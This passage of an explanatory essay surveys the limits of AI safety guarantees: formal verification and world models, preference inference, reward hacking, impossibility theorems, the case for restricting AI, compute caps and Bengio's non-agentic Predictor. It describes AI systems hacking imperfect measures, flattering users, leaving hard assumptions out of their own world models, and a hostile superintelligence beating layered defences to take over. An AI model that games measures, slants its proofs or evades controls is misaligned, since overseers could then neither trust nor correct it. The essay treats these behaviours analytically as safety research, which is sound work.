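Each addition brings new assumptions. If two sensors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, the chance that both fail that day is one in a million, but only if the failures are independent. A fault in a shared power supply could disable both.

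The chemist is the hardest case to include in the proof, because the world model would have to cover what people do with advice. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests a partial remedy. The AI system would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which leaves little room for hidden influence. This works for a question with one right answer, but when a chemist asks for a good way to make a drug, there may be thousands.

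### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guarantees from formal verification will not cover the most serious threats from AI in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

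Dickson also argues that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to measure the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes of data. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesis machine, a buyer would have to confirm that the physical machine is the one the proof describes. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would require intensive and continuous physical inspection.

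The co-author replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 °C can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. The laboratory's second assumption works the same way, since it gives a maximum rate of heating and not the actual rate. For viruses, the co-author proposes checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one might. This check would be sound but not complete, since it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

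This answers Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would be enough, but it doesn't show that the smaller check is feasible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting DNA directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

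In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued against Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary experience. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise those laws. Such a revision is unlikely to matter for the vessel, since new physics would hardly change how fast a heater warms a liquid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a more practical difficulty, which is that nobody can work out from physical laws alone whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation.

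Another commenter pointed out that even software can be hard to model. If engineers prove that a program does everything its owner wants, it could still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server by sending a series of ordinary requests. To rule this out, they would need to describe every system the program might reach.

The case for Guaranteed Safe AI is therefore strongest in small, well-understood domains. The co-author's reply recommends it for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a conservative model of human psychology. A model that allowed every possible human response would be conservative, but almost no useful system could be proven safe under it.

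Engineers can also check a model's assumptions while the system runs. If the liquid warms by 3 °C in a second, a monitor can cut the power and hand over to a simpler backup system. A safety guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, so monitoring makes sense even with a proof. This answers a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, who objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The monitor helps only if it detects the failed assumption in time for the backup to prevent the damage.

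### What cheaper proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. People had done both for an operating system kernel, seL4, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to match people with PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. AI wrote several proofs that year, including a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the effort of writing proofs is now a much smaller obstacle.

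The laboratory can now get a new proof after every software update, and it can try weaker assumptions, such as a sensor error of 3 °C, to see whether the controller is still safe. With that error it isn't, because a reading of 77 °C could mean the liquid is at 80 °C, and one more second of heating could take it to 82 °C. Some verification problems remain intractable in the worst case, but the laboratory can choose a controller that is easy to verify.

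Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions true. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but expected much less help with modelling and specification. AI can help there too, for example by finding cases in which two proposed specifications conflict. But measurements are still necessary to show whether the model fits the vessel, because a proof checker can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the model. False assumptions can even make a proof easier to find. If a developer rewards an AI system for delivering safety proofs and also lets it write the world model, the system has an incentive to leave out whatever makes the proof difficult. People therefore need to review the model and the specification most carefully when proofs are easy to produce.

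### Learning what people want from what they do

A temperature limit is easy to write down, but a general assistant would need a much broader specification. One idea is for AI systems to infer what people want from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. In their proof, the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation but assumes nothing about how rational the person is.

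Suppose a technician always turns down the heat when an alarm sounds. At least three explanations fit:

- The technician wants to save the sample and acts sensibly.
- The technician wants to ruin the sample but always chooses the worst way to do so.
- The technician wants nothing and acts from habit.

The same three kinds of explanation fit everything the technician will ever do, so more observation can't decide between them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The second is the first with both the wants and the planner reversed, which takes hardly any extra description, and the third may be simpler than either. This part of the argument assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones.

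People nevertheless judge each other's aims constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and suggest building such assumptions into AI systems. For instance, an engineer could assume that technicians don't want to burn themselves. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it means that somebody has to choose the assumptions.

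### Optimising an imperfect measure

People could instead write down an approximate measure of what they want and have an AI system maximise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is safe. They call a measure "hackable" if it ranks some policy (a way of behaving) above another that is actually better.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the measure counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, the measure never ranks a worse choice above a better one. Now suppose that the robot can also act at random:

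| Policy | Average score on the measure | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The measure scores the second policy higher, although the owner would prefer the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a pair of policies always exists if the system may use any policy, including random ones, unless the measure ranks all policies exactly as the owner does or either ranking rates all policies equally. They assume a finite set of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful measures that are not hackable always exist.

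The definition is very strict, because one badly ranked pair makes a measure hackable, even if no training process would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues say a hackable measure is far from certain to be hacked, but they cite an experiment in which optimising imperfect measures led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which counts a measure as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than some ordinary baseline, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a way to correct measures so that they provably can't be hacked under this definition.

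The temperature limit avoids part of the problem because the controller doesn't maximise anything. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. But if the AI system also maximises how much product it makes, that measure can still be hackable even when the temperature stays within the limit.

### When reasonable principles conflict

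It may be impossible to write down a measure of what is good for everyone, even if people know their own values. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. It relies less on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, because some of the theorem's constraints may not apply to AI systems.

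One theorem, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, combines four principles that many people find plausible. Suppose that a welfare level of 100 is very high and that 3 is barely above zero:

1. Some population in which everyone is at 100 is at least as good as any population whose members are all barely above zero.
2. Raising everyone in it to 101 and adding many people at 1 doesn't make things worse.
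3. If enough people have joined, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 2, because that removes the inequality.
4. It is better still for everyone to be at 3.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the large population at 3 is better than the original population at 100, which contradicts step 1. So no ranking can respect all four principles if it compares every pair of populations and is consistent (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C).

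Eckersley proposes that an AI system treat some outcomes as incomparable and, for example, ask a person before choosing between them. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in such a circle must be uncertain, because if only one were uncertain, the others would determine it. He argues that systems that allocate medical care already face smaller versions of these conflicts. A controller that only keeps a vessel below 80 °C doesn't have to rank populations.

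### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they agree about what they are trying to achieve. There are N participants and M objectives, and each objective assigns a value to every possible state of a task. Participants agree if their estimates of each objective's expected value differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that they can do this with a number of messages of the order of

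MN<sup>2</sup>D + M<sup>3</sup>N<sup>7</sup>/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>)

where D is the largest number of states in any task. The proof assumes perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages, who know what information each of them starts with. They need not start with the same beliefs.

The main difficulty is the number of states, D, which is about a trillion if 40 yes-or-no facts describe a task. Nayebi also proves a lower bound on the work required, and concludes from it that no method can avoid this work when there are exponentially many tasks or participants. Limited computing power and noisy messages add a further exponential increase.

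These results count against a plan to have every person and every AI system agree about everything. They matter less for a laboratory with one objective and a few relevant facts, because M, N and D are small. Agreement is also different from safety, since a chemist and an AI system can agree on a dangerous plan, and the controller keeps the vessel below 80 °C even if they disagree.

### Values that change, and a short list of catastrophes

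The values that an AI system must respect may not stay fixed. Großmann argues that AI systems change the preferences and values by which people judge them, which he calls "performative target shift". For example, people who spend years with AI systems that act on their own initiative may come to accept more initiative from them. A system that met the original specification would then have helped change what people want from the next system. People could update the specification regularly, but each update would reflect values that AI had already influenced.

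One could reply that preventing a few named catastrophes doesn't require a full theory of human values. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin by securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. In replying to the critics, the co-author likewise says that Guaranteed Safe AI usually specifies which states a system must not enter, rather than everything that people prefer. This is a good answer to much of the argument about values. A ban on making the smallpox virus doesn't depend on a ranking of all possible populations or on what a technician secretly wants. People are also unlikely to start wanting smallpox to return, though their views about how much initiative a machine should take may well change.

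Großmann objects that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society can combine in ways that nobody foresees. A list of forbidden products offers no protection against a danger that isn't on it. The laboratory could instead use a list of permitted products and refuse everything else, including new drugs, until someone approves it. But approval can become out of date. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on very similar binding, and the same work could help someone make the pathogen more dangerous.

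## Does the lack of a guarantee justify restricting AI?

A laboratory that refuses to make anything nobody has approved loses some useful drugs in return for safety. Some researchers want governments to treat AI in a similar way and allow only the kinds of system that people know how to make safe. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No method guarantees safety for every system in an open class, such as all systems that can run any program or act anywhere in the world.
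2. A failure of such a system could be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Nobody can show that the chance of such a failure is acceptably low.
4. There are narrower classes of system for which people can show this.
5. So people should build and use only systems in those narrower classes.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a related argument Yampolskiy made in a podcast interview. He compared guaranteeing AI safety forever to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done that, and people might not survive the first serious mistake. But safety doesn't require bug-free software, because permission settings can stop a faulty agent from doing damage.

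### Which limits matter

The impossibility results support the first premise, but a theorem about a class of systems may have no bearing on the one that somebody wants to build. Before a limit can count against that system, someone has to show that it applies to the system and that it leaves people exposed to a harm that matters. The limits discussed so far differ greatly on both points:

| Limit | Does it apply to the company's agent? | What harm could result? |
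|---|---|---|
| No system can carry out the order "Disobey!" | Yes | None |
| No checker can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe | Yes, if the agent writes unrestricted programs with no time limit | Loss of the records, if the agent can reach them |
| Clean tests can't rule out different behaviour in untested situations | Yes | Whatever the agent's permissions allow |
| Nobody can contain the effects of machines that maintain and reproduce themselves (Ellen's claim) | No, because people supply its electricity, chips and repairs | Human extinction |

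Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden action in the theorems is one specified event, not a model of harm, so somebody still has to work out which actions are harmful. Pérez-Acle also wants researchers to take a single application and justify exactly which programs the agent may submit, what an observer can see and which programs the gatekeeper must admit. Even where the theorems apply, people who write rules have three options short of banning the agent. They can require something that a program visibly does, accept a list of approved programs that leaves out some safe ones, or enforce the rule while the program runs.

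### A thousand small failures or one disaster

If an AI system fails once in a million uses, it will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Yao makes a similar calculation for a system that takes 1,000 decisions a second and gets one in a billion wrong. It would make a mistake every 11.6 days, or about 31 a year. Yao counts each mistake as a catastrophe, but the error rate doesn't measure how serious a mistake is, and one might be no worse than a misspelt name.

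If the failures are independent, their number is easy to predict. A billion uses will almost certainly produce between 900 and 1,100 failures. If each costs $500 to fix, the company can set aside about half a million dollars and learn from the early failures how to prevent later ones.

Now suppose that all billion uses rely on copies of the same model, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance of a shared fault that makes every use fail. The average number of failures is the same, but almost everything else is different:

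| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of no failures | Practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that every use fails | Practically zero | One in a million |

With a shared fault, the company would probably never see a failure, and if it did, it would have no earlier ones to learn from.

The difference matters even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A thousand accidents that each kill one person cause 1,000 deaths. A one-in-eight-million chance of killing all eight billion people also comes to 1,000 expected deaths. But after an accident, the survivors can investigate, compensate the families and change the design. Extinction would leave nobody to do this and would prevent later generations from existing.

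Großmann gives three reasons why rare failures might add up to a serious risk. People may use a system millions of times, a system that copies itself can spread one failure to many others, and competition may favour behaviour that helps a system persist at the expense of alignment. Heavy use alone might produce only manageable failures. Copying and competition are better reasons to fear a catastrophe because they could make a single fault widespread, but we can't infer from them how likely that is.

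### How low is low enough?

To test the third premise, we need a standard for an acceptably low risk. Risk analysts often use an F-N curve, which gives the highest acceptable frequency F of accidents that kill N people. Yao uses the form

F × N<sup>α</sup> ≤ k

where k is a constant and α is at least 1, so that tolerance falls at least in proportion to the number of deaths. Suppose that α is 1 and that people would accept an accident that kills one person every thousand years. Then an accident that kills 1,000 people must have a chance below one in a million per year, and one that kills eight billion must have a chance below one in eight trillion. To show this by testing alone, people would have to run the system for about 24 trillion years without such an accident.

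Yao concludes that the acceptable error rate approaches zero as AI becomes more capable. This assumes the possible damage grows without limit, but an accident can't kill more people than exist. Even if we also count a finite number of future people, the acceptable rate stays above zero, though it may be far too low for anyone to demonstrate that a system meets it.

*We have no science of safe AI*, by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, defends the third premise differently. They adapt a method for assessing electronic systems in cars, which considers how severe a failure would be, how likely it is and how much control the user would have. They argue that failures of advanced AI could be more severe than those of aircraft or nuclear power stations, and that nobody can reliably estimate their likelihood or how much control users would have. METR did judge the risk from Anthropic's models to be low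 in 2026, but mainly because their capabilities were limited.

The third premise is therefore plausible for systems that could cause extinction. But a proof couldn't meet a standard of one in eight trillion either, because nobody is that certain of the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the outside world. The fourth premise can still be true because narrower systems have an easier standard to meet. If the worst accident with a chemical vessel would kill ten people, the acceptable chance is one in 10,000 per year, which engineers can hope to demonstrate. So a restriction that limits the possible damage can help even if it doesn't make the system easier to verify.

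*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) gives another reason to accept the fourth premise. A narrow AI system has finitely many choices, so people could in theory guard against every bad one, though in practice there may be too many to check. A narrow system can also do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. Großmann describes a program that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police observe more crime there, so the program sends even more police. This cycle can escalate out of control even if the police accurately record what they see.

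Janků and colleagues argue that safety requirements should depend on what a system can do, not on its intended use. They give the example of a drone built for family photographs that could also carry a heavy load, and they point out that a general-purpose AI model can take on a new role whenever a user gives it new instructions.

### Who has to prove what?

The conclusion also needs the premise that people shouldn't risk an irreversible catastrophe for any benefit unless someone has shown that the risk is acceptably low. Ellen bases this premise on the precautionary principle in *The Control Problem*, the online essay that presents the argument about self-sufficient machinery. Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who says control is possible. He points out that computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has proved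 that advanced AI can be controlled.

The lack of a proof that control is possible is not evidence that it is impossible. Who should have to provide a proof depends on which mistake would be worse. It is reasonable to demand one from a developer whose system could kill everyone, but not from the maker of a spell checker. Yampolskiy goes further and says that the only definitive way to refute his findings is to prove mathematically that AI safety is possible. Yet he also quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who advises people to look carefully at other kinds of methods when someone proves that one kind can't solve a problem.

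### Nobody verifies people either

One objection is that the lack of a proof can't be reason enough for a ban, because the same standard would rule out relying on people. Companies, hospitals and armies depend on people whose good behaviour nobody can prove, and most operating systems are unverified too. Yampolskiy himself thinks that the problem of controlling humans can be used to show that AI is uncontrollable.

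In the comments on *The Control Problem*, Ellen answers that a child who ignores instructions does only local damage, and that children who harm others tend to suffer for it themselves. Self-sufficient machines could do harm across the planet without suffering from it. This is a good reply, but it relies on the scale of the harm rather than the lack of verification. Society already makes the same distinction among people. A shop trusts one cashier with the till, but an army should not let one officer launch a nuclear missile alone. The comparison with people therefore supports limiting what unverified systems can do more than banning them.

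Most technology is also only approximately safe. According to Yao, commercial aviation has reached a reliability of about 99.9999% after a century of learning from fatal crashes. People accept this level of risk partly because investigators can use each crash to help prevent the next one. Großmann agrees that many uses of AI don't need perfect behaviour. Approximate safety is enough when people can notice failures and repair the damage, but it is harder to defend when the first serious failure might leave no chance to recover.

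Janků and colleagues add that other industries work much harder for their approximate safety, and say that drug companies spend 45 times more on safety than AI companies do. They get this figure by dividing the share of drug companies' research budgets that goes to safety (roughly 90%) by the share of published AI research that concerns it (2%). The ratio means little because it compares a share of spending with a share of papers.

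### Does a hostile AI face the same limits?

If people can't fully predict or control an AI system, a hostile AI system may not be able to fully predict or control people either. Yampolskiy argues similarly that malicious users won't be able to exploit AI fully. Chaos, the rapid growth of small differences, limits every kind of intelligence. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After eight hits, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to about 39 centimetres. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that nobody can eliminate this uncertainty, because quantum effects limit how precisely anyone can measure the starting position.

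AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to the human brain. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best possible copy would stop matching it within about a second. An AI system might therefore be unable to find the perfect way to manipulate someone by testing messages on a simulation of their brain. But much human behaviour is still predictable, as AI Impacts accepts, and swindlers manipulate people without any such simulation.

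Yampolskiy also offers a proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. If they could predict all its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves, so they would be just as intelligent. At most, this rules out predicting every decision. A chess player who can't foresee a stronger program's moves can still predict that it will win.

These limits don't make people a match for superintelligence. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits but says they wouldn't stop an AI system from outsmarting humanity and taking over. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also finds that AI could greatly surpass people despite real limits on prediction. AI Impacts doubts that people could compete with a superintelligence even with help from narrow AI.

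The objection is stronger if people would shut down a hostile AI system after one failed attempt. Yampolskiy points out that defenders have to protect every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. But such a system would have to beat all the defences the first time. If it had an 80% chance of beating each of ten independent defences, it would have only about an 11% chance of beating all ten. The chance would be much higher if the defences shared a weakness. The objection therefore supports using several separate restrictions rather than relying on one, but it doesn't support having none.

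### What restraint costs, and who pays

A developer that restrains itself leaves the others free to continue. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If one developer stops, that falls to about 7.8%, and the benefit could disappear if the others hire its staff and speed up. Yampolskiy expects less restricted designs to win in the long run, because safety is an extra constraint on performance. But he also says nobody, including its programmers, would benefit from uncontrolled AI. Developers who believe this have a reason to agree on joint limits.

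Countries that agreed to restrict AI would then have to trust each other to keep the agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country could convince its rivals that it won't use AI to overpower them. It might have to show that its systems lack certain dangerous capabilities and that it has no powerful systems its rivals don't know about. Both are hard to confirm because they are claims that something is absent. The dangerous capabilities might also emerge as AI improves in general, so the country might have to remove them deliberately. It would have to prove all this without revealing how to build better AI.

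Restrictions also have drawbacks when everyone obeys them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* notes that they rule out some safe actions. They could also delay advances that save lives. Suppose that during ten years without advanced AI, 100 million people would die whom new medicines would have saved. That is 1.25% of eight billion. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points, counting only people alive today. Counting future generations would lower this threshold. No impossibility theorem gives an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk.

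Yampolskiy wants people to be able to undo whatever choice they make. This favours restriction, because governments can lift a ban but nobody can reverse extinction. However, a ban could also do irreversible harm if it delayed medicine that would have prevented deaths.

A broad ban could also slow safety research, since AI agents now write formal proofs and help explain what neurons do. But a government could exempt much of this work, because people can check a proof without trusting the system that wrote it. To keep other benefits, Yampolskiy suggests combining many powerful but narrow systems, each easier to control than a single general one. He hopes this would trade some general ability for safety, but says the combination might act as a general system. Großmann warns that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole.

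### What different researchers conclude

Engineers can design around some limits without banning anything. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. The paper reports that the accuracy of language models falls sharply beyond a certain number of reasoning steps, between 19 and 31 for the twelve architectures studied, and that more training can't move this boundary. A designer can calculate the boundary beforehand and hand longer calculations to an external tool. This approach works well when someone can calculate where the limit lies, but nobody can yet calculate when an economy of self-reproducing machines would become dangerous.

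Großmann draws a more political conclusion. Because no certificate can permanently settle whether AI is safe, people should keep monitoring its effects on society, reassess which uses to restrict and make institutions more resilient. For example, sending hundreds of applications to a public office used to take a lot of time or money. AI agents can now do it so quickly and cheaply that they might overwhelm the office, even if every application is legitimate. Großmann wants developers and institutions to respond to such problems together. This approach is sensible for harms that people can notice and repair, but it offers less protection against a catastrophe that leaves no time to respond.

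Janků and colleagues want developers to guarantee safety before they build more powerful models. Until then, they recommend making developers liable for harm, monitoring the use of computing power and forbidding some systems, such as those that can copy and improve themselves. Yampolskiy, one of those colleagues, argued in a 2022 paper that no such guarantee is possible for superintelligence. If he is right, their demand would permanently ban superintelligence. His own conclusion in that paper is milder. He says that AI will never be completely safe but that people can make it safer in proportion to their efforts, so he calls for more safety research and for governments to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans.

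Ellen thinks that people should never come close to building self-sufficient machinery. Ellen's *Designing for perpetual control* compares keeping such machinery safe to building a perpetual motion machine, and argues that a verified proof that safety is impossible should shift resources from control research to stopping the machinery's development. The comparison assumes that keeping the machinery safe is impossible, which is what Ellen needs to prove. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law of physics rules out a machine whose risk falls quickly enough for it to stay safe.

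The case for restriction doesn't depend on such a law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) therefore calls for an aggressive policy response. In a 2022 passage that Ellen quotes, Yudkowsky says researchers are not on course to solve the problem in time, but that he isn't claiming it is impossible in principle.

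An impossibility proof would matter more for how long the restrictions should last. MIRI wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem, which assumes that it may be solvable. If Ellen is right about self-sufficient machinery, nobody will ever make it safe, and a ban on building it would have to be permanent.

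## Restricting the design of a system

Developers and governments can restrict advanced AI without banning it entirely by limiting particular properties of a design, such as what a system knows, how long it runs without approval or how much computing power goes into training it. Each limit reduces a different control problem, but people can rely on it only if someone can check that the developer has complied.

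### Seven properties to limit

| Property | Difficulty that a limit eases | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of ability | The specification and the world model have to cover everything the system does | Test the system on tasks outside its field |
| Autonomy | People react too slowly to stop a bad decision | Inspect the software that makes the system wait for approval, and its logs |
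| Dangerous knowledge | Tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations | Examine the training data, and measure how much retraining brings the knowledge back |
| Self-modification | A proof or test covers only the version that people examined | Compare the installed system with the approved copy |
| Lasting memory | Behaviour can depend on everything the system did before | Inspect every place where it can store information |
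| Outside connections | No checker can predict what every program will do | Inspect the hardware and the permissions |
| Training compute | Weak overseers struggle to judge much stronger systems | Count the chips and record their use |

Self-modification and outside connections are the easiest to check, because the inspector doesn't have to understand the system. To check whether the company's agent has changed itself, an engineer can compute a short fingerprint of its program and weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. This wouldn't reveal a successor that the agent had built on a rented computer, so the company would also need to limit the agent's connections. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even an isolated system can affect the world through the people who operate it, and that internet access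 gives it far more influence, since someone could lead an organisation entirely online.

Memory multiplies the situations that testers have to cover. Suppose the agent does 1,000 types of job. If it starts each job afresh, there are 1,000 cases to test. If it remembers its last ten jobs, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible histories before each new one. Switching off its built-in memory doesn't solve this problem if it can leave notes for itself in a file.

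Breadth of ability is the hardest to check. A system that fails a chemistry test may lack chemistry ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Developers can more easily show that they trained a system only on a narrow kind of data, such as weather records, but that does not help with a language model trained on text about a wide range of subjects.

### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence, and developers to build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these three properties. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures extremely well but does little else.

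His essay suggests rules that become stricter as a system combines more of these properties:

| System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the risk, possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk |
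| Above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The combination matters for control because each property removes a different safeguard. People can write a fuller specification for a narrow system, approve each step of one that isn't autonomous, and check the work of one that is less capable than they are. But two of the properties may be enough for a disaster, since a system that designed viruses on its own would be extremely dangerous even if it were narrow.

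The rules would also affect products already in use. Aguirre counts a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and as strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision. The leading coding agents of late 2026 arguably meet both definitions, and the models behind them are general. Governments that adopted the rules today would have to review those agents.

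The compute caps apply to a system whatever its properties. Aguirre's example is a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running it. The training cap limits how capable a model can become, while the running cap limits how fast it can work, which would reduce the CEO's problem. If a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, the large model's training counts towards the small model's total. Otherwise a developer could split one project into several, each under the cap.

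Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Large clusters of chips would report their computing activity and could keep running only with regular authorisation from a remote "governor". He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, so they would pay even if they had been careful. Developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could avoid strict liability, which would give them a commercial reason to accept limits.

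### An AI system without goals

Bengio and his co-authors would remove a different property, the pursuit of goals. In their 2025 paper, they say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence, greatly limits the ability to act, and is supposed to have no goals. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions.

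Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people, and Bengio and colleagues fear that they also pick up human drives such as self-preservation from that text. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", a language model learns that people write such things. The Scientist AI would record that a certain person wrote it and separately estimate whether it is true. The person's hopes, mistakes or lies might help explain why the sentence exists, but the system would have no reason to adopt them.

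*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a formal safety argument. It requires that training never reward the system, now called the Predictor, for what happens as a result of its answers. Developers train it on a fixed set of data and score it only on how closely its probabilities match what those data support. A chatbot that learns from users' approval has an incentive to flatter them, but flattery would not raise the Predictor's score.

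The Predictor could also screen an ordinary agent's actions. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and a separate layer compares the Predictor's forecast of the consequences with a safety threshold before allowing the installation. The company could block any patch with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying customer records. If its agent installed 1,000 patches a day, all just under that threshold, the company would still lose records about once every ten days. It therefore has to set the threshold based on how many actions the agent will perform.

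The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would be too likely to cause a given harm even with this guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

We group all the Predictors that could exist at the start of training by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

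The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If harm required 40 warnings to fail, and each failed independently half the time, the chance would be about one in a trillion. But the errors may not be independent. A single mistake, such as classifying a harmful chemical as harmless, might cause the Predictor to omit all 40 warnings. The theorem doesn't supply values for R and C, so the guarantee depends on informal arguments that both are small.

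The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, dangers that the data don't reveal, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

Money and computing power for the project have grown faster than the evidence that it works. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. But the safety paper only states requirements for the step that separates facts from claims and doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

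### Removing an ability or suppressing it

Developers can restrict a model's abilities by suppressing them, so that the model still has them but rarely uses them, or by removing them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is suppression. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data comes much closer to removal, because the model never learns it.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proves that if training only multiplies each output's probability by some positive number, every output that was possible before training is still possible afterwards, because the product of two positive numbers is never zero. For example, if a harmful answer had a probability of one in 1,000 and training makes it a million times less likely, its probability is still one in a billion.

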